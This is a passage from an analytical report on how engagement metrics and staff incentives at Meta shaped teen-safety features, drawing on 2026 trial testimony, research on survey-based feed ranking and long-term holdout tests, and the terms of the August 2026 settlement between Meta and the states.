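The self-review covers six of the eleven months that Volichenko spent on the wellbeing team. During those six months, Mosseri, the head of Instagram, measured his success partly by how long teenagers stayed in the app, while a small team below him worked on tools to make them leave it. The self-review doesn't show that Mosseri knew about the proposal for a new default, and the reports of Volichenko's testimony don't identify who rejected it. The self-review also doesn't show how the company rated Mosseri or how much of his pay depended on teenagers' time in the app.

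According to the Daily Journal, Zuckerberg had told Congress that he did not set goals for the Instagram team to increase time spent. That could be literally true if Mosseri chose the goal himself, or if Zuckerberg distinguished between a goal for an executive and goals for the teams below. An engineer several levels down would probably not have noticed the difference, because a team that wants support from the head of the app has good reason to learn his goals.

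### Meta's defence of time spent

Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that he had stopped giving teams specific goals for time spent and had them focus on "utility and value instead". He still saw time spent as a proxy for whether people found Instagram valuable, reasoning that people do more of what is useful to them. He also saw it as one of the few figures a company could use to compare itself with competitors. Luciano-Adams notes that most of the documents showing a focus on time dated from 2017 or 2018, which fits his account that the practice ended.

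He also denied that Meta gains by keeping people on its apps for as long as possible. He said it is bad for the company in the long term when people use a product more than they want to, and that he cared little about the next quarter. Mosseri made the same argument a week earlier (Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). In a separate trial in Tennessee, Tessa Lyons, a vice president of product at Instagram, acknowledged that Meta knew some teenagers used the app more than they wanted, and said it had built tools in response to give them more control (MLex (2026)).

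If people stopped using Instagram, that would be good evidence that they no longer valued it, and any company would want to know. But increased use doesn't necessarily mean that people value it more. Mark Lanier, the plaintiff's lead lawyer, asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted to it. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg answered. He accepted that it could be true, but didn't think it applied to Instagram.

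As with YouTube's watch time, a rise in time spent can't settle that disagreement, because both explanations predict it. Meta would have to ask people whether they were glad they spent the time, or make it easier to stop and see how many people stopped.

Take a Break does the second of these. Teenagers could dismiss the message with one tap, so those who valued what they were doing could have carried on almost uninterrupted. Executives who feared large declines from it must have expected many teenagers to stop when prompted. That expectation fits badly with the idea that time spent is a good proxy for value. It doesn't refute the idea, because an interruption can put people off things they enjoy, and some teenagers might have switched to TikTok, which would have hurt Instagram without helping them.

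Zuckerberg also testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. This weakens the suggestion that Meta keeps them scrolling for this year's profits, but the company could still want them as long-term users. An internal presentation from December 2018 reported that people who joined Facebook at 11 had almost four times the long-term retention of those who joined at 20. The comparison doesn't prove that joining early makes people loyal, because early joiners may differ in other ways. But an executive who believed that it does would want to keep teenagers on the app even if they brought in little revenue now, and Zuckerberg's stated lack of interest in the next quarter makes that motive more plausible.

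### Béjar on reviews and pay

Arturo Béjar, the states' first witness in Oakland, was an engineering director at Facebook until 2015 and returned from 2019 to 2021 as a contractor working on wellbeing at Instagram. He testified that reviews and pay for employees working on user-facing products depended mostly on how many users those products had and how long those users stayed (Ortutay (2026), in *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). According to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026), he named daily active users and meaningful social interactions among the metrics Meta used to reward employees. "All roads lead to time in the product," he said.

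In 2021 Haugen told senators that a link between MSI and bonuses was only her best theory, but Béjar stated it as fact, under oath. However, he was not at Facebook when it adopted MSI in 2018, and he came back as a contractor. As a director before 2015 he would have known how the company rated engineers, but for the later period he may have relied on documents and colleagues. His statement about time spent could also be true of his first period at Facebook without contradicting Zuckerberg, who agrees that the company had time goals then.

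Béjar's evidence on safety tools was similar to Volichenko's. He called Take a Break "designed to fail", because few people change a setting, and compared it to an airbag that drivers have to switch on every time they get into the car. He also said that Meta was very good at detecting fake accounts but had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of users it suspected were under 13. An engineer who spent half a year finding underage users would have had no target to meet and might have reduced the number of active users.

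That metric may have been missing because of managers' priorities. Lanier quotes an email from February 2020 about whether to build software to detect children who lied about their age. Its author called Meta's position on underage users "just indefensible". The product organisation replied that other work mattered more, and the recommendation was that, unless leaders insisted, it would leave the work until the law required it. Managers had discussed the problem openly and decided against working on it.

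In most of his testimony, Béjar also placed responsibility with the company's leadership rather than its review system. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he told the jury. Brian Boland, who spent eleven years at the company and became a vice president, testified similarly in Los Angeles that Zuckerberg sometimes called a "lockdown" to tell the whole company what mattered most. Zuckerberg had called lockdowns for mobile phones and competition with Google, Boland said, but never for user safety. If Béjar and Boland are right, new review criteria would change little unless Zuckerberg also set new priorities.

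Meta asked the court to exclude Béjar's testimony because he had sent self-deleting Signal messages that it considered relevant to its defence (Swift, *Meta moves to block 'star' witness Bejar testimony*, 2026). It also argued that his opinions went beyond the work he had done. Under cross-examination by Stekloff, Béjar agreed that his safety colleagues were qualified, that he respected them, and that none of the risks he had worked on had been solved (Michigan Public, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026).

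Stekloff's questions suggested another explanation for slow progress, that protecting teenagers is hard even for capable people who are trying. This is persuasive for bullying, which takes many forms and is often misread by software, but it poorly explains the refusal to turn on a reminder that Instagram had already built.

### What the courts decided

The New Mexico verdict came on March 24, 2026, and the Los Angeles verdict came the next day (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). New Mexico had accused Meta of breaking the state's consumer protection law by failing to disclose what it knew about addiction and the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. The case has led to an order to change the platforms in that state and to $942 million in damages and penalties. Of that amount, a court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a mental health fund for teenagers (The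 Next Web's *Meta’s first witness told a jury the problem was Mark Zuckerberg’s culture*).

The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman, known in court as KGM, who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. She was awarded $6 million in total. YouTube has appealed.

The New Mexico case was about what Meta had told the public, and the Los Angeles case was about whether two products had harmed one person, so neither jury had to decide how Meta rewards its staff. Lawyers used Mosseri's review and the time-spent documents to show what executives wanted, but a juror could have found Meta liable without believing that reviews or bonuses had influenced any engineer. Volichenko did not testify in either case, so the verdicts don't show that jurors accepted his account of the break reminder.

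Sums of this size are also unlikely to outweigh concern for core metrics by themselves. Meta takes in about $200 billion a year, so the New Mexico total is less than two days' revenue. The states' case in Oakland was a much larger threat. Meta told the court that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. The states had not adopted that figure, and SBS reported that they would seek around $200 billion.

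The Oakland trial began on 18 August. The jury's role was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would have made the final decision. Meta and the states settled later that month, while the states were still presenting their case, so neither the jury nor the judge decided why Instagram had left the reminder off.

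## Judging feeds by surveys and long-term results

Concern for core metrics kept Instagram from turning on its break reminder, so one remedy is to change the metrics. A company could ask people what they think of the posts in their feeds, or wait longer before deciding whether a change has worked. Facebook asked people about posts in 2020, but it chose the weaker of two ways to act on their answers because the stronger one led people to open Facebook less often.

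### The "bad for the world" experiments

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes experiments at Facebook, based on a summary that the company's engineers and data scientists posted for colleagues. Facebook had surveyed people, asking them to label posts from their feeds "good for the world" or "bad for the world". People were more likely to choose "bad for the world" for posts that had reached many people. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), an account of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, cites an internal Facebook analysis in which this pattern was strongest among the top 1–2% of posts by reach.

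A Facebook team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then tested a feed that demoted them. People saw fewer objectionable posts. According to the summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," so the team tested a second version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, while sessions and time spent held steady, and Facebook approved it.

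Roose and colleagues give no figures for the drop in sessions or the harm that either version prevented. The nearest published figure comes from a related test that year, in which views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days when Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time.

Outsiders can't judge the compromise without the figures, and a simple count of demotions could make it look better than it was. Suppose the first version cut views of the worst 5% of posts by 80%, and the second cut views of the worst 20% by 15%. If every post starts with the same audience, the first removes 4% of all views and the second 3%, so the concession seems small. But the worst 5% of posts keep 85% of their audience under the second version, compared with 20% under the first.

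A Facebook spokesman told the reporters that the company never changed the news feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the reporters' sources had no power over such decisions. That may be true, but the summary gives the fall in sessions as the reason for trying a different approach. Sessions, rather than users' opinions of the posts, served as a guardrail metric.

### From a survey answer to a ranking signal

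To use surveys in ranking, a company has to collect answers from a sample of users, predict how everyone else would answer, and decide how much weight to give the predictions. The Chinese video company Kuaishou has published unusually full details of how it does this in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). Its app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the people who see it respond, so the company gets fewer than 100 answers per million views.

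Survey answers are so few compared with clicks and watch times that they would have little effect on a ranking model trained on all the data together. Kuaishou therefore uses a small, dedicated part of the model to learn from the survey which of two videos a person found more satisfying. The company then uses those preferences to correct the main ranking.

Predictions of survey answers are usually weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions correlated at about 0.2 with people's real answers. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, a model with that correlation picks the better-rated of two posts about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That small advantage can still improve a feed that makes billions of choices.

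Weak predictions also stay close to the average. If 70% of viewers are satisfied with a typical post, a well-calibrated model with a correlation of 0.2 will give most posts between about a 61% and a 79% chance of satisfying a viewer. In the invented ranking example near the start, the quarrel about a road scheme scored 0.76 and the holiday photograph 0.53 when a comment had a weight of 10. Suppose the model gives the photograph a 79% chance of satisfying the viewer and the quarrel 61%. If satisfaction has a weight of 1, the quarrel still ranks first, by 1.37 to 1.32, and the photograph overtakes it only if the weight is above about 1.3. A company can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by satisfaction even if the weight it sets is too low to change the order.

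The people who answer may not be typical either. Kuaishou shows its survey only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so anyone who dislikes a video and swipes away after two seconds is not surveyed about it.

Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. Workshop participants often got different results when they asked people whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, nearly everyone gives a 4 or 5, which may explain why YouTube once offered choices ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

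The survey question also determines whose interests count. Facebook now asks viewers of Reels, its short videos, "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). A teenager with an eating disorder could honestly give a dieting video the top rating. Asking whether a post is "bad for the world" at least encourages people to think about others. By contrast, the Twitter feed that researchers built from users' stated preferences kept most of the insults aimed at the other side.

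Outsiders can't easily rig a random survey, because they can't choose to receive it. Buttons such as "report" and "see less" are easier to manipulate, and people have used them to make opponents' posts less visible. Some platforms now cap the effect of these buttons or give less weight to users who abuse them.

The company's own staff have more room to cheat. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That choice was meant to reduce harm, but a team with an engagement goal could just as easily choose a question whose answers rise with watch time.

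Li and colleagues found that dissatisfied viewers also watched and interacted less than usual, and they treat this agreement as evidence that their survey works. Some agreement is reassuring, but a survey that always agreed with behaviour would add nothing, because surveys are valuable for identifying the videos that people watch to the end and wish they hadn't.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle the matter

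*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl and the host refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side decides whether to open the app. Each post it wants is worth *v*, and looking at any post costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each post there is a chance *q* that the considered side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it, but the person can't leave while the impulsive side is hooked, which happens after each post with chance *p*. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". On average, for someone who opens the app:

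posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the posts the person wanted, and the second covers the posts they saw after they had had enough. The table uses *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts wanted | Unwanted posts | Total viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.900 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
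| Holds interest for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| More moreish | 0.900 | 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.900 | 0.909 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

An A/B test that measures visit length shows a 50% gain for both the second and third feeds, even though one raises the visit's value to the user by 50% and the other halves it. If moreishness rises beyond its level in the last row, the user's considered side stops opening the app. Engagement therefore climbs steadily and then collapses, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

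The model partly supports Instagram's use of sessions as its main metric, because the user's considered side decides whether to visit. But sessions fall only after a feed has already become worse for its users. The user of the third feed has lost half the benefit and still visits. At that point, only people with something better to do will have left, so a company should worry if fewer people visit and their visits get longer.

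Surveys can help distinguish a feed that people value from one that they find hard to leave. A company can ask people how they feel after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls as sessions get longer, the feed is probably both valuable and hard to leave. The company can also ask how long people meant to stay. Low regret is a poor target by itself, though, because an app that nobody uses would also meet it.

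Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that wants only to make its users happy. If the company treats longer visits as a sign of happiness, it still chooses the feed that is harder to stop using. This complicates the case against performance reviews, because a well-meaning engineer with no bonus at stake would make the same mistake with the same data. New review criteria would also need a new way to measure user happiness.

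The model assumes that a person's considered preferences show what is good for them, but someone may plan an evening of lectures, watch comedy instead and be glad of it the next day. The model also assumes that people can accurately judge what an average visit is worth to them, which may be least true of those who most regret their use.

### Waiting a year for the result

Facebook once ran an experiment for more than a year in which some users received only the notifications most relevant to them. Their time on Facebook fell at first, but after a year they were spending more time there than the control group, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop with staff from 15 platforms. The summary gives no figures for either change.

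Another Facebook experiment showed the reverse pattern. The company removed several quality checks from the ranking for a random group of users. Removing the checks that demoted clickbait and pages full of ads had the biggest effect. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts and were more active on most measures. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Instagram has launched changes for much smaller gains, so an engineer who had removed the clickbait check for all users would have had excellent results for that half-year.

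Which team gets the credit can depend on the review date, as this invented example shows. In January, one team sends more notifications and another sends fewer, each to its own random group of users. The table compares each group's time spent with that of a holdout group that keeps the old notifications. Each effect changes by 0.15 percentage points a month.

| Months after launch | More notifications | Fewer notifications |
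|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.2% | −1.2% |
| 3 | +0.75% | −0.75% |
| 6 | +0.3% | −0.3% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | −0.6% | +0.6% |

At the end of June, the first team reports a gain and the second reports a loss. Suppose an engineer on the first team earns $150,000 and gets an individual percentage of 125% instead of 100%. Under Facebook's old bonus formula, with a target of 15%, the higher percentage adds about $2,800 to the engineer's bonus for the half-year. By the following January, the holdout shows that the second team was right, but the first team has already received its bonuses.

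Even a year may be too short for a change to make up the time it loses early on. The second team's users averaged 0.3% less time than the holdout over those twelve months, and the company doesn't recover the lost time until month 16. An executive who answers to investors every quarter could know that fewer notifications were better and still put off the change.

Reversals like this seem to be rare. Most of Sigerson's participants thought the published literature exaggerates them, because a reversal makes a better story. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months. But two months is much shorter than a year, and companies usually stop tests with bad early results, so few of those tests run long enough for the results to recover. The participants also agreed that reversals are more likely when a change affects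 the quality of content, which is the kind of change integrity teams propose.

The size of an effect changes over time more often than its direction. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes around a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect grows along a smooth curve, a seven-day test captures about 15% of it. A review at the end of June captures nearly all the effect of a change launched in January, but only about half the effect of one launched at the start of June. Twice-yearly reviews therefore also reward changes whose benefits arrive quickly.

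Companies try to avoid waiting for long-term results by finding early signs of them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks for actions on Pinterest that predict return visits. Once the researchers controlled for how many posts people had seen, several shallow signals that had seemed promising became negative predictors of return visits, while saving a post remained a positive one.

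Short-term metrics used to predict long-term results are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. One participant in Sigerson's workshop warned that if activity after seven days predicts activity after 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days. Short-term activity would then rise but no longer predict long-term activity.

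A longer test also catches only harm that eventually drives people away. Sigerson and colleagues state that platforms care about long-term business results. To detect harm to people who stay, a company would have to run the long test and also ask them about their wellbeing.

### What to reward engineers for

Cunningham and colleagues describe four levels at which companies set targets: goals for a whole company or team, goals measured against a holdout over six to twelve months, metrics that decide launches after a week or two, and weights in the ranking score. In 2020 Facebook factored users' opinions into the ranking score but still used sessions to decide launches. Proposals to change staff incentives therefore concentrate on the first three levels.

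The most developed proposal is to judge feeds by long holdouts, in which some users keep the old version of a feed while others get the new one. Moehring and colleagues, in *Better Feeds*, want the law to require a new holdout every year, lasting at least twelve months. Platforms would publish how many people in each group were still active after one, six and twelve months, along with each group's survey answers and scores on measures of harm and wellbeing. Independent auditors would check the comparison, partly because a company could make the new version look better by neglecting the old one.

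In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, this is a better measure of the neglected task, and it would catch the notification mistake in the example above. It works much less well for rating individuals. A holdout gives one result for everything that changed in a year, so an engineer responsible for one launch in a hundred has little influence on it and can't take much credit for it. People may also leave a team before the result arrives. The data scientist who worked on Instagram's break reminder left the wellbeing team after about eleven months, which would have been too soon for a twelve-month result.

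General wellbeing would be an especially unreliable basis for bonuses because ranking changes usually move it by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD). In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its switch to meaningful social interactions, which Zuckerberg had justified on grounds of wellbeing. It found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had the new ranking and a group held back from it for six months. If the groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected a difference of 0.02 SD. This shows how hard it would be to measure a single team's effect. To detect an effect of 0.005 SD reliably, a company would need more than 600,000 answers from each group, and with fewer, luck would decide most of the ratings.

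Narrower goals are easier to measure. One platform advised the workshop that "a narrow scope works", since a team can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers even if it can't make teenagers happier in general.

Surveys about specific harms can also help credit staff for preventing them. Meta has regularly asked samples of users whether they had experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the previous seven days. In 2020 Instagram compared users who had received its recent changes with a holdout group that had not, and found that the changes had made bullying less severe but no less common. An integrity engineer could cite that result in a self-assessment if the team's goal covered severity as well as the number of victims. Such surveys would not help staff whose job is to prevent rare disasters.

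The *Better Feeds* design lets platforms give urgent safety fixes to the holdout group as well as to everyone else, which is plainly right for a change that prevents suicides. But if both groups get the fix, comparing them can't show its effect, so the engineers who built it need other evidence for their performance reviews.

A guardrail with a veto blocks harmful launches without rewarding good ones. In the multitask example, a reward of 20 on engagement led the engineer to spend 30 hours on engagement and 10 on wellbeing, and the product's long-run value was 300. If her employer keeps the same reward but rejects any work done with less than 15 hours on wellbeing, she spends 25 hours on engagement and 15 on wellbeing, and the value rises to 375. She has no reason to spend more than 15 hours on wellbeing. The employer also needs a measure good enough to tell when she falls short, and someone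 willing to enforce the limit. In 2020, Facebook could have reversed the roles of the same two metrics, allowing launches that reduced sessions somewhat but blocking any that made the feed worse for the world by more than a set margin.

Giving integrity staff separate managers would follow Holmström and Milgrom's advice to split the jobs. A manager whose own rating doesn't depend on sessions can then judge their work fairly. Facebook already had much of this separation in 2020, when one executive ran integrity and another ran the news feed, but the integrity side didn't control the ranking.

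After that year's election, employees proposed giving more weight in the ranking to a secret score that rated the quality of news publishers, and Zuckerberg agreed. Mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less so, and some staff asked to keep the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, said the company had never planned to make the change permanent. A separate reporting line protects the people who propose such changes, but they still need approval from whoever runs the feed, so the reporting line would work best combined with the veto.

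None of these proposals uses the theory's simplest remedy, which is to reward engagement less. A company could give feed engineers steadier pay and base their ratings only partly on metrics. Engineers would then put in somewhat less effort, and their ratings would depend more on managers' opinions, which many employees distrust. The company could also delay promotions and ask candidates whether the gains from their previous year's launches had lasted. That would favour people who stay in one job over those whose teams are often reorganised.

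### What companies had adopted by 2026

Survey-based ranking is now common. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop used predicted survey answers, and YouTube has done so for years. Kuaishou tested its system for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in two settings. In both, "satisfied" answers rose (by 0.93% and 0.53%), "dissatisfied" answers fell (by 0.65% and 1.13%), and watch time rose (by 0.56% and 0.46%). Kuaishou has since deployed the system.

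In January 2026, Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* reported that a model trained on the "match your interests" survey had improved engagement, retention and satisfaction on Reels. According to Social Media Today, the match between recommendations and people's true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%. An increase that large probably reflects how well the model predicts survey answers more than how much people's feeds improved.

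Some companies have also begun to look at longer-term results. Sigerson and colleagues report that at least seven platforms run some tests of single features for three months or more. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest search system that favours posts people are likely to save and return to. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram had substantially cut its notifications, with no decline in engagement, by choosing the ones that would most affect what a person did. Its earlier model had chosen notifications that people were likely to click, even if they would have opened the app anyway.

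In nearly all of these cases, the company reported that engagement or retention rose or held steady. That is good for users, because companies will keep changes that don't hurt these metrics. But these cases don't show what companies would do if satisfaction rose and visits fell, as happened at Facebook in 2020.

There is much less evidence that companies have changed how they judge staff. Teams do have goals based on holdouts lasting six to twelve months, but Cunningham and colleagues list the typical measures as posts viewed, daily users and quality. Two platforms at the workshop used surveys of overall satisfaction to assess launches or long-term progress, and they agreed that most ranking changes were too small to change the results. A Facebook document from 2020 describes such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

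In March 2025 Moehring and colleagues found that platforms' public descriptions of their ranking systems did not mention the metrics used to judge the teams behind them. They want auditors to check any list of metrics that companies must publish, since a company could easily publish one set and rate its engineers on another. A law Minnesota passed in 2024 requires platforms to disclose how they weigh quality and users' stated preferences against engagement, as well as every product experiment on more than 1,000 users, including any harm found.

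## The August 2026 court settlement between Meta and the states

Better metrics help only if executives choose to use them, but a court can limit how much engagement a team can gain, whatever the team's goals. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did this on 26 August 2026, when she approved a settlement that ended the states' trial against Meta in Oakland. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denied the states' allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

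The agreement sets rules for Meta's products, requires an outside audit and schedules payments, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The article's detailed description includes no terms on employees' pay, promotions or performance reviews, and none that restrict the goals Meta may set for its teams. On this account, Meta could comply fully and still give a product manager a higher rating for increasing the time teenagers spend on Instagram.

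### What Meta must change for teenagers

These rules apply to users aged 13 to 17 in the places that settled.

| Measure | What Meta must do | Exceptions and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Stop access after two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined | Messaging, settings and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count |
| Night block | Close both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. | Messaging and settings stay open |
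| Notifications | Mute them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | Security notices get through, as do message alerts in school hours |
| Pauses | Interrupt after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after 15 minutes without a break | Meta chooses the design, within limits |
| Like counts | Hide them on everyone's posts | A supervising parent can restore them |
| Non-personalised feed | Offer a chronological feed of followed accounts | The teenager or a parent has to choose it |

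The two-hour limit applies to all of a teenager's accounts combined, including any that Meta's software can match by device, phone number or email address. Only a supervising parent can approve a looser limit. New Mexico, which took its own case to judgment, has a limit of 90 hours a month, or an average of three hours a day.

Managers had refused to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default, even for new 13-year-olds. About four years later, with the states seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties, Meta accepted a much stricter limit that shuts teenagers out of the feed. A large enough legal threat can evidently outweigh concern for core metrics.

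The chronological feed is optional, as the little-used break reminder originally was. But Meta must offer the feed within 10 days of identifying a new teenage account and again every 90 days, unless the teenager turns off the prompts. Meta must not preselect an answer. More teenagers may therefore switch, and those who do would probably spend less time on the apps, as adults did when researchers gave them chronological feeds in 2020.

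For teenagers who don't switch, the agreement restricts some kinds of content but otherwise doesn't change the personalised ranking, so it does little about outrage. Hiding like counts might help slightly, because Brady and colleagues found that people learn to post outrage when it earns them likes, and teenagers who can't see the count learn this less strongly. But the rule covers only what teenagers see, so the ranking can still favour posts that attract likes.

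### How a team would respond to the limit

Suppose a team working on a feed for 100 teenagers finds a change that would make each of them spend 10% longer on it. The figures are invented.

| Teenagers | Minutes each, no limit | Minutes each, two-hour limit | Minutes gained from the change, no limit | Minutes gained, two-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 light users | 45 | 45 | 270 | 270 |
| 30 regular users | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
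| 10 heavy users | 210 | 120 | 210 | 0 |
| Total for all 100 | 7,800 | 6,900 | 780 | 570 |

The limit reduces total use by about 12%, and the team gains nothing by keeping the heaviest users on longer. That is an improvement if those users are the most likely to regret their time. But the change still raises total time by 8.3%, an enormous success by Instagram's usual standard for a launch. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the court has removed the reward for engagement above two hours, kept it below that limit, and added no reward for wellbeing.

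Many teenagers may never reach the limit. Average Instagram use was 40 minutes a day in 2023, according to internal figures, although that average includes adults and excludes time on Facebook.

The exemptions give the team another way to improve its numbers. A teenager who spends two hours on short videos has to stop. If the feed replaces 30 of those minutes with a long video, the teenager has used only 90 minutes of the allowance and can stay for another 30. PPC Land calls this "an explicit incentive" to move teenagers toward longer formats.

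The agreement blocks some obvious ways around the limit. Compilations of short clips and videos padded with a still image don't count as long videos. When a teenager reaches the limit, Meta may not suggest messaging, a long video or another of its apps. As PPC Land describes it, that ban starts at the limit, so engineers could still rank long videos higher earlier in the day. A 25-minute documentary may be better for a teenager than 50 clips, but the exemption for long videos also covers a 25-minute rant.

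The agreement also doesn't limit the number of visits, which is Instagram's main metric for launches. A teenager can use up two hours in four visits or in forty. Muting notifications makes it harder to prompt extra visits, but on a school day ordinary alerts can still get through for eight hours, from 7 to 8 a.m. and from 3 to 10 p.m. A notifications team with a goal for visits would have a reason to concentrate its alerts in those hours.

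The order may make safety work easier for managers. Volichenko testified that they feared having to explain a fall in usage, and they can cite the order as the reason. Meta can also lower teams' goals to account for the fall. A manager who wanted to go further than the order, for example with a 90-minute limit, would still have to justify the additional fall in usage.

### Targets for safety work

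Several terms could affect performance reviews indirectly, because they create targets that someone at Meta has to meet. Béjar had complained to the jury that Meta had no goals for checking the ages of users it suspected were under 13. Meta now has a year to build and test a model that finds such users. It must then set a target for how many of their accounts it will remove in the second year. The auditor will tell the states whether the target is reasonable, and Meta must explain in writing if it misses the target.

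Meta must also limit how often it mistakes teenagers for adults, since those teenagers would escape the restrictions. Within a year, age checks that Meta licenses from other companies must misclassify no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. Meta's own methods may initially misclassify up to 14% and 7%, respectively. When teenagers report potentially harmful content in English or Spanish, Meta must have processes designed to give them a decision within six hours in at least 90% of cases.

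These targets make protective work easier to reward, because an engineer who cuts the error rate from 14% to 10% can show managers the result. But staff could also meet the targets in unhelpful ways. Software that labelled everyone a teenager would never mistake a teenager for an adult, though Meta would lose too much adult engagement to want that. Moderators can meet a six-hour deadline by rejecting reports without reading them carefully, which may be why the agreement lets teenagers appeal when a review finds no violation. The number of underage accounts removed has the same flaw as Facebook's old count of fake accounts, because it rises when more children sign up.

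The settlement sets no target for how effective the pauses must be. Meta must give the auditor data on how the pauses work for teenagers who average more than 60 or 90 minutes a day. To be presumed compliant, it must assess the pauses, consider changes, and either make them or record why it declined. A pause that most teenagers ignore could apparently stay in place if Meta documented its reasons for not changing it.

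### What the auditor can see and do

Meta and a committee of up to six state attorneys general choose the auditor together. The auditor may examine staff, systems, raw data, internal documents and communications, so long as they are reasonably relevant to whether Meta has carried out the product terms. Meta, the committee and the auditor then agree on a plan that includes the metrics. If they can't agree, the auditor sets the plan, so Meta can't veto metrics that might embarrass it.

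Control over the metrics matters because Meta and the states have already argued about how to count time. *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that a judge ordered Meta to supply updated figures on time spent after the states argued that the company had skewed the earlier ones downward. If the method for enforcing a two-hour limit missed 10% of the minutes, a teenager could stay on for about two hours and 13 minutes.

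Meta may withhold legally privileged material, but it must describe what it withheld and why. This exception could be important because Meta's lawyers edited its wellbeing team's slides. If lawyers are involved early in research on harm, Meta may be able to claim privilege for some of it.

When the auditor finds a serious gap, Meta must write a plan to correct it and get the auditor's approval within 90 days. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The auditor can also take concerns directly to the states' committee. If the auditor found an internal plan to raise teenagers' viewing of exempt videos, the states could learn of it, but PPC Land describes no term that would forbid the plan.

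The public will learn much less. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that an independent check on Meta's statements was important, but that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The auditor must publish a summary of each final report, leaving out confidential or proprietary material. Outsiders may therefore read that the pauses are working without learning how many teenagers stopped scrolling.

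The agreement also bars Meta from making misleading claims about how well its safety features for teenagers work. If Meta now published a post like Mosseri's about the break reminder, the states could challenge it as misleading. The auditor has no role in enforcing this rule.

Meta and the states had until 26 October to select the auditor. The pauses and the feed option are due in late December 2026, and the daily limit and night block in late February 2027. Evidence about how teenagers and product teams respond will therefore come in 2027 at the earliest, and the auditor's first public summary will come later.

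### Payments that depend on rivals

News reports gave different totals for what Meta will pay. PPC Land added up the amounts in the agreement's schedules and got slightly over $17.2 billion.

| Payment | $ million |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed, in ten instalments | 11,657 |
| States' investigation and legal costs | 75 |
| Separate claims about Facebook data shared with outsiders | 459 |
| Paid only if rivals accept similar terms | 5,024 |
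| Maximum | 17,215 |

The higher figure of $18 billion includes a separate settlement with Texas worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

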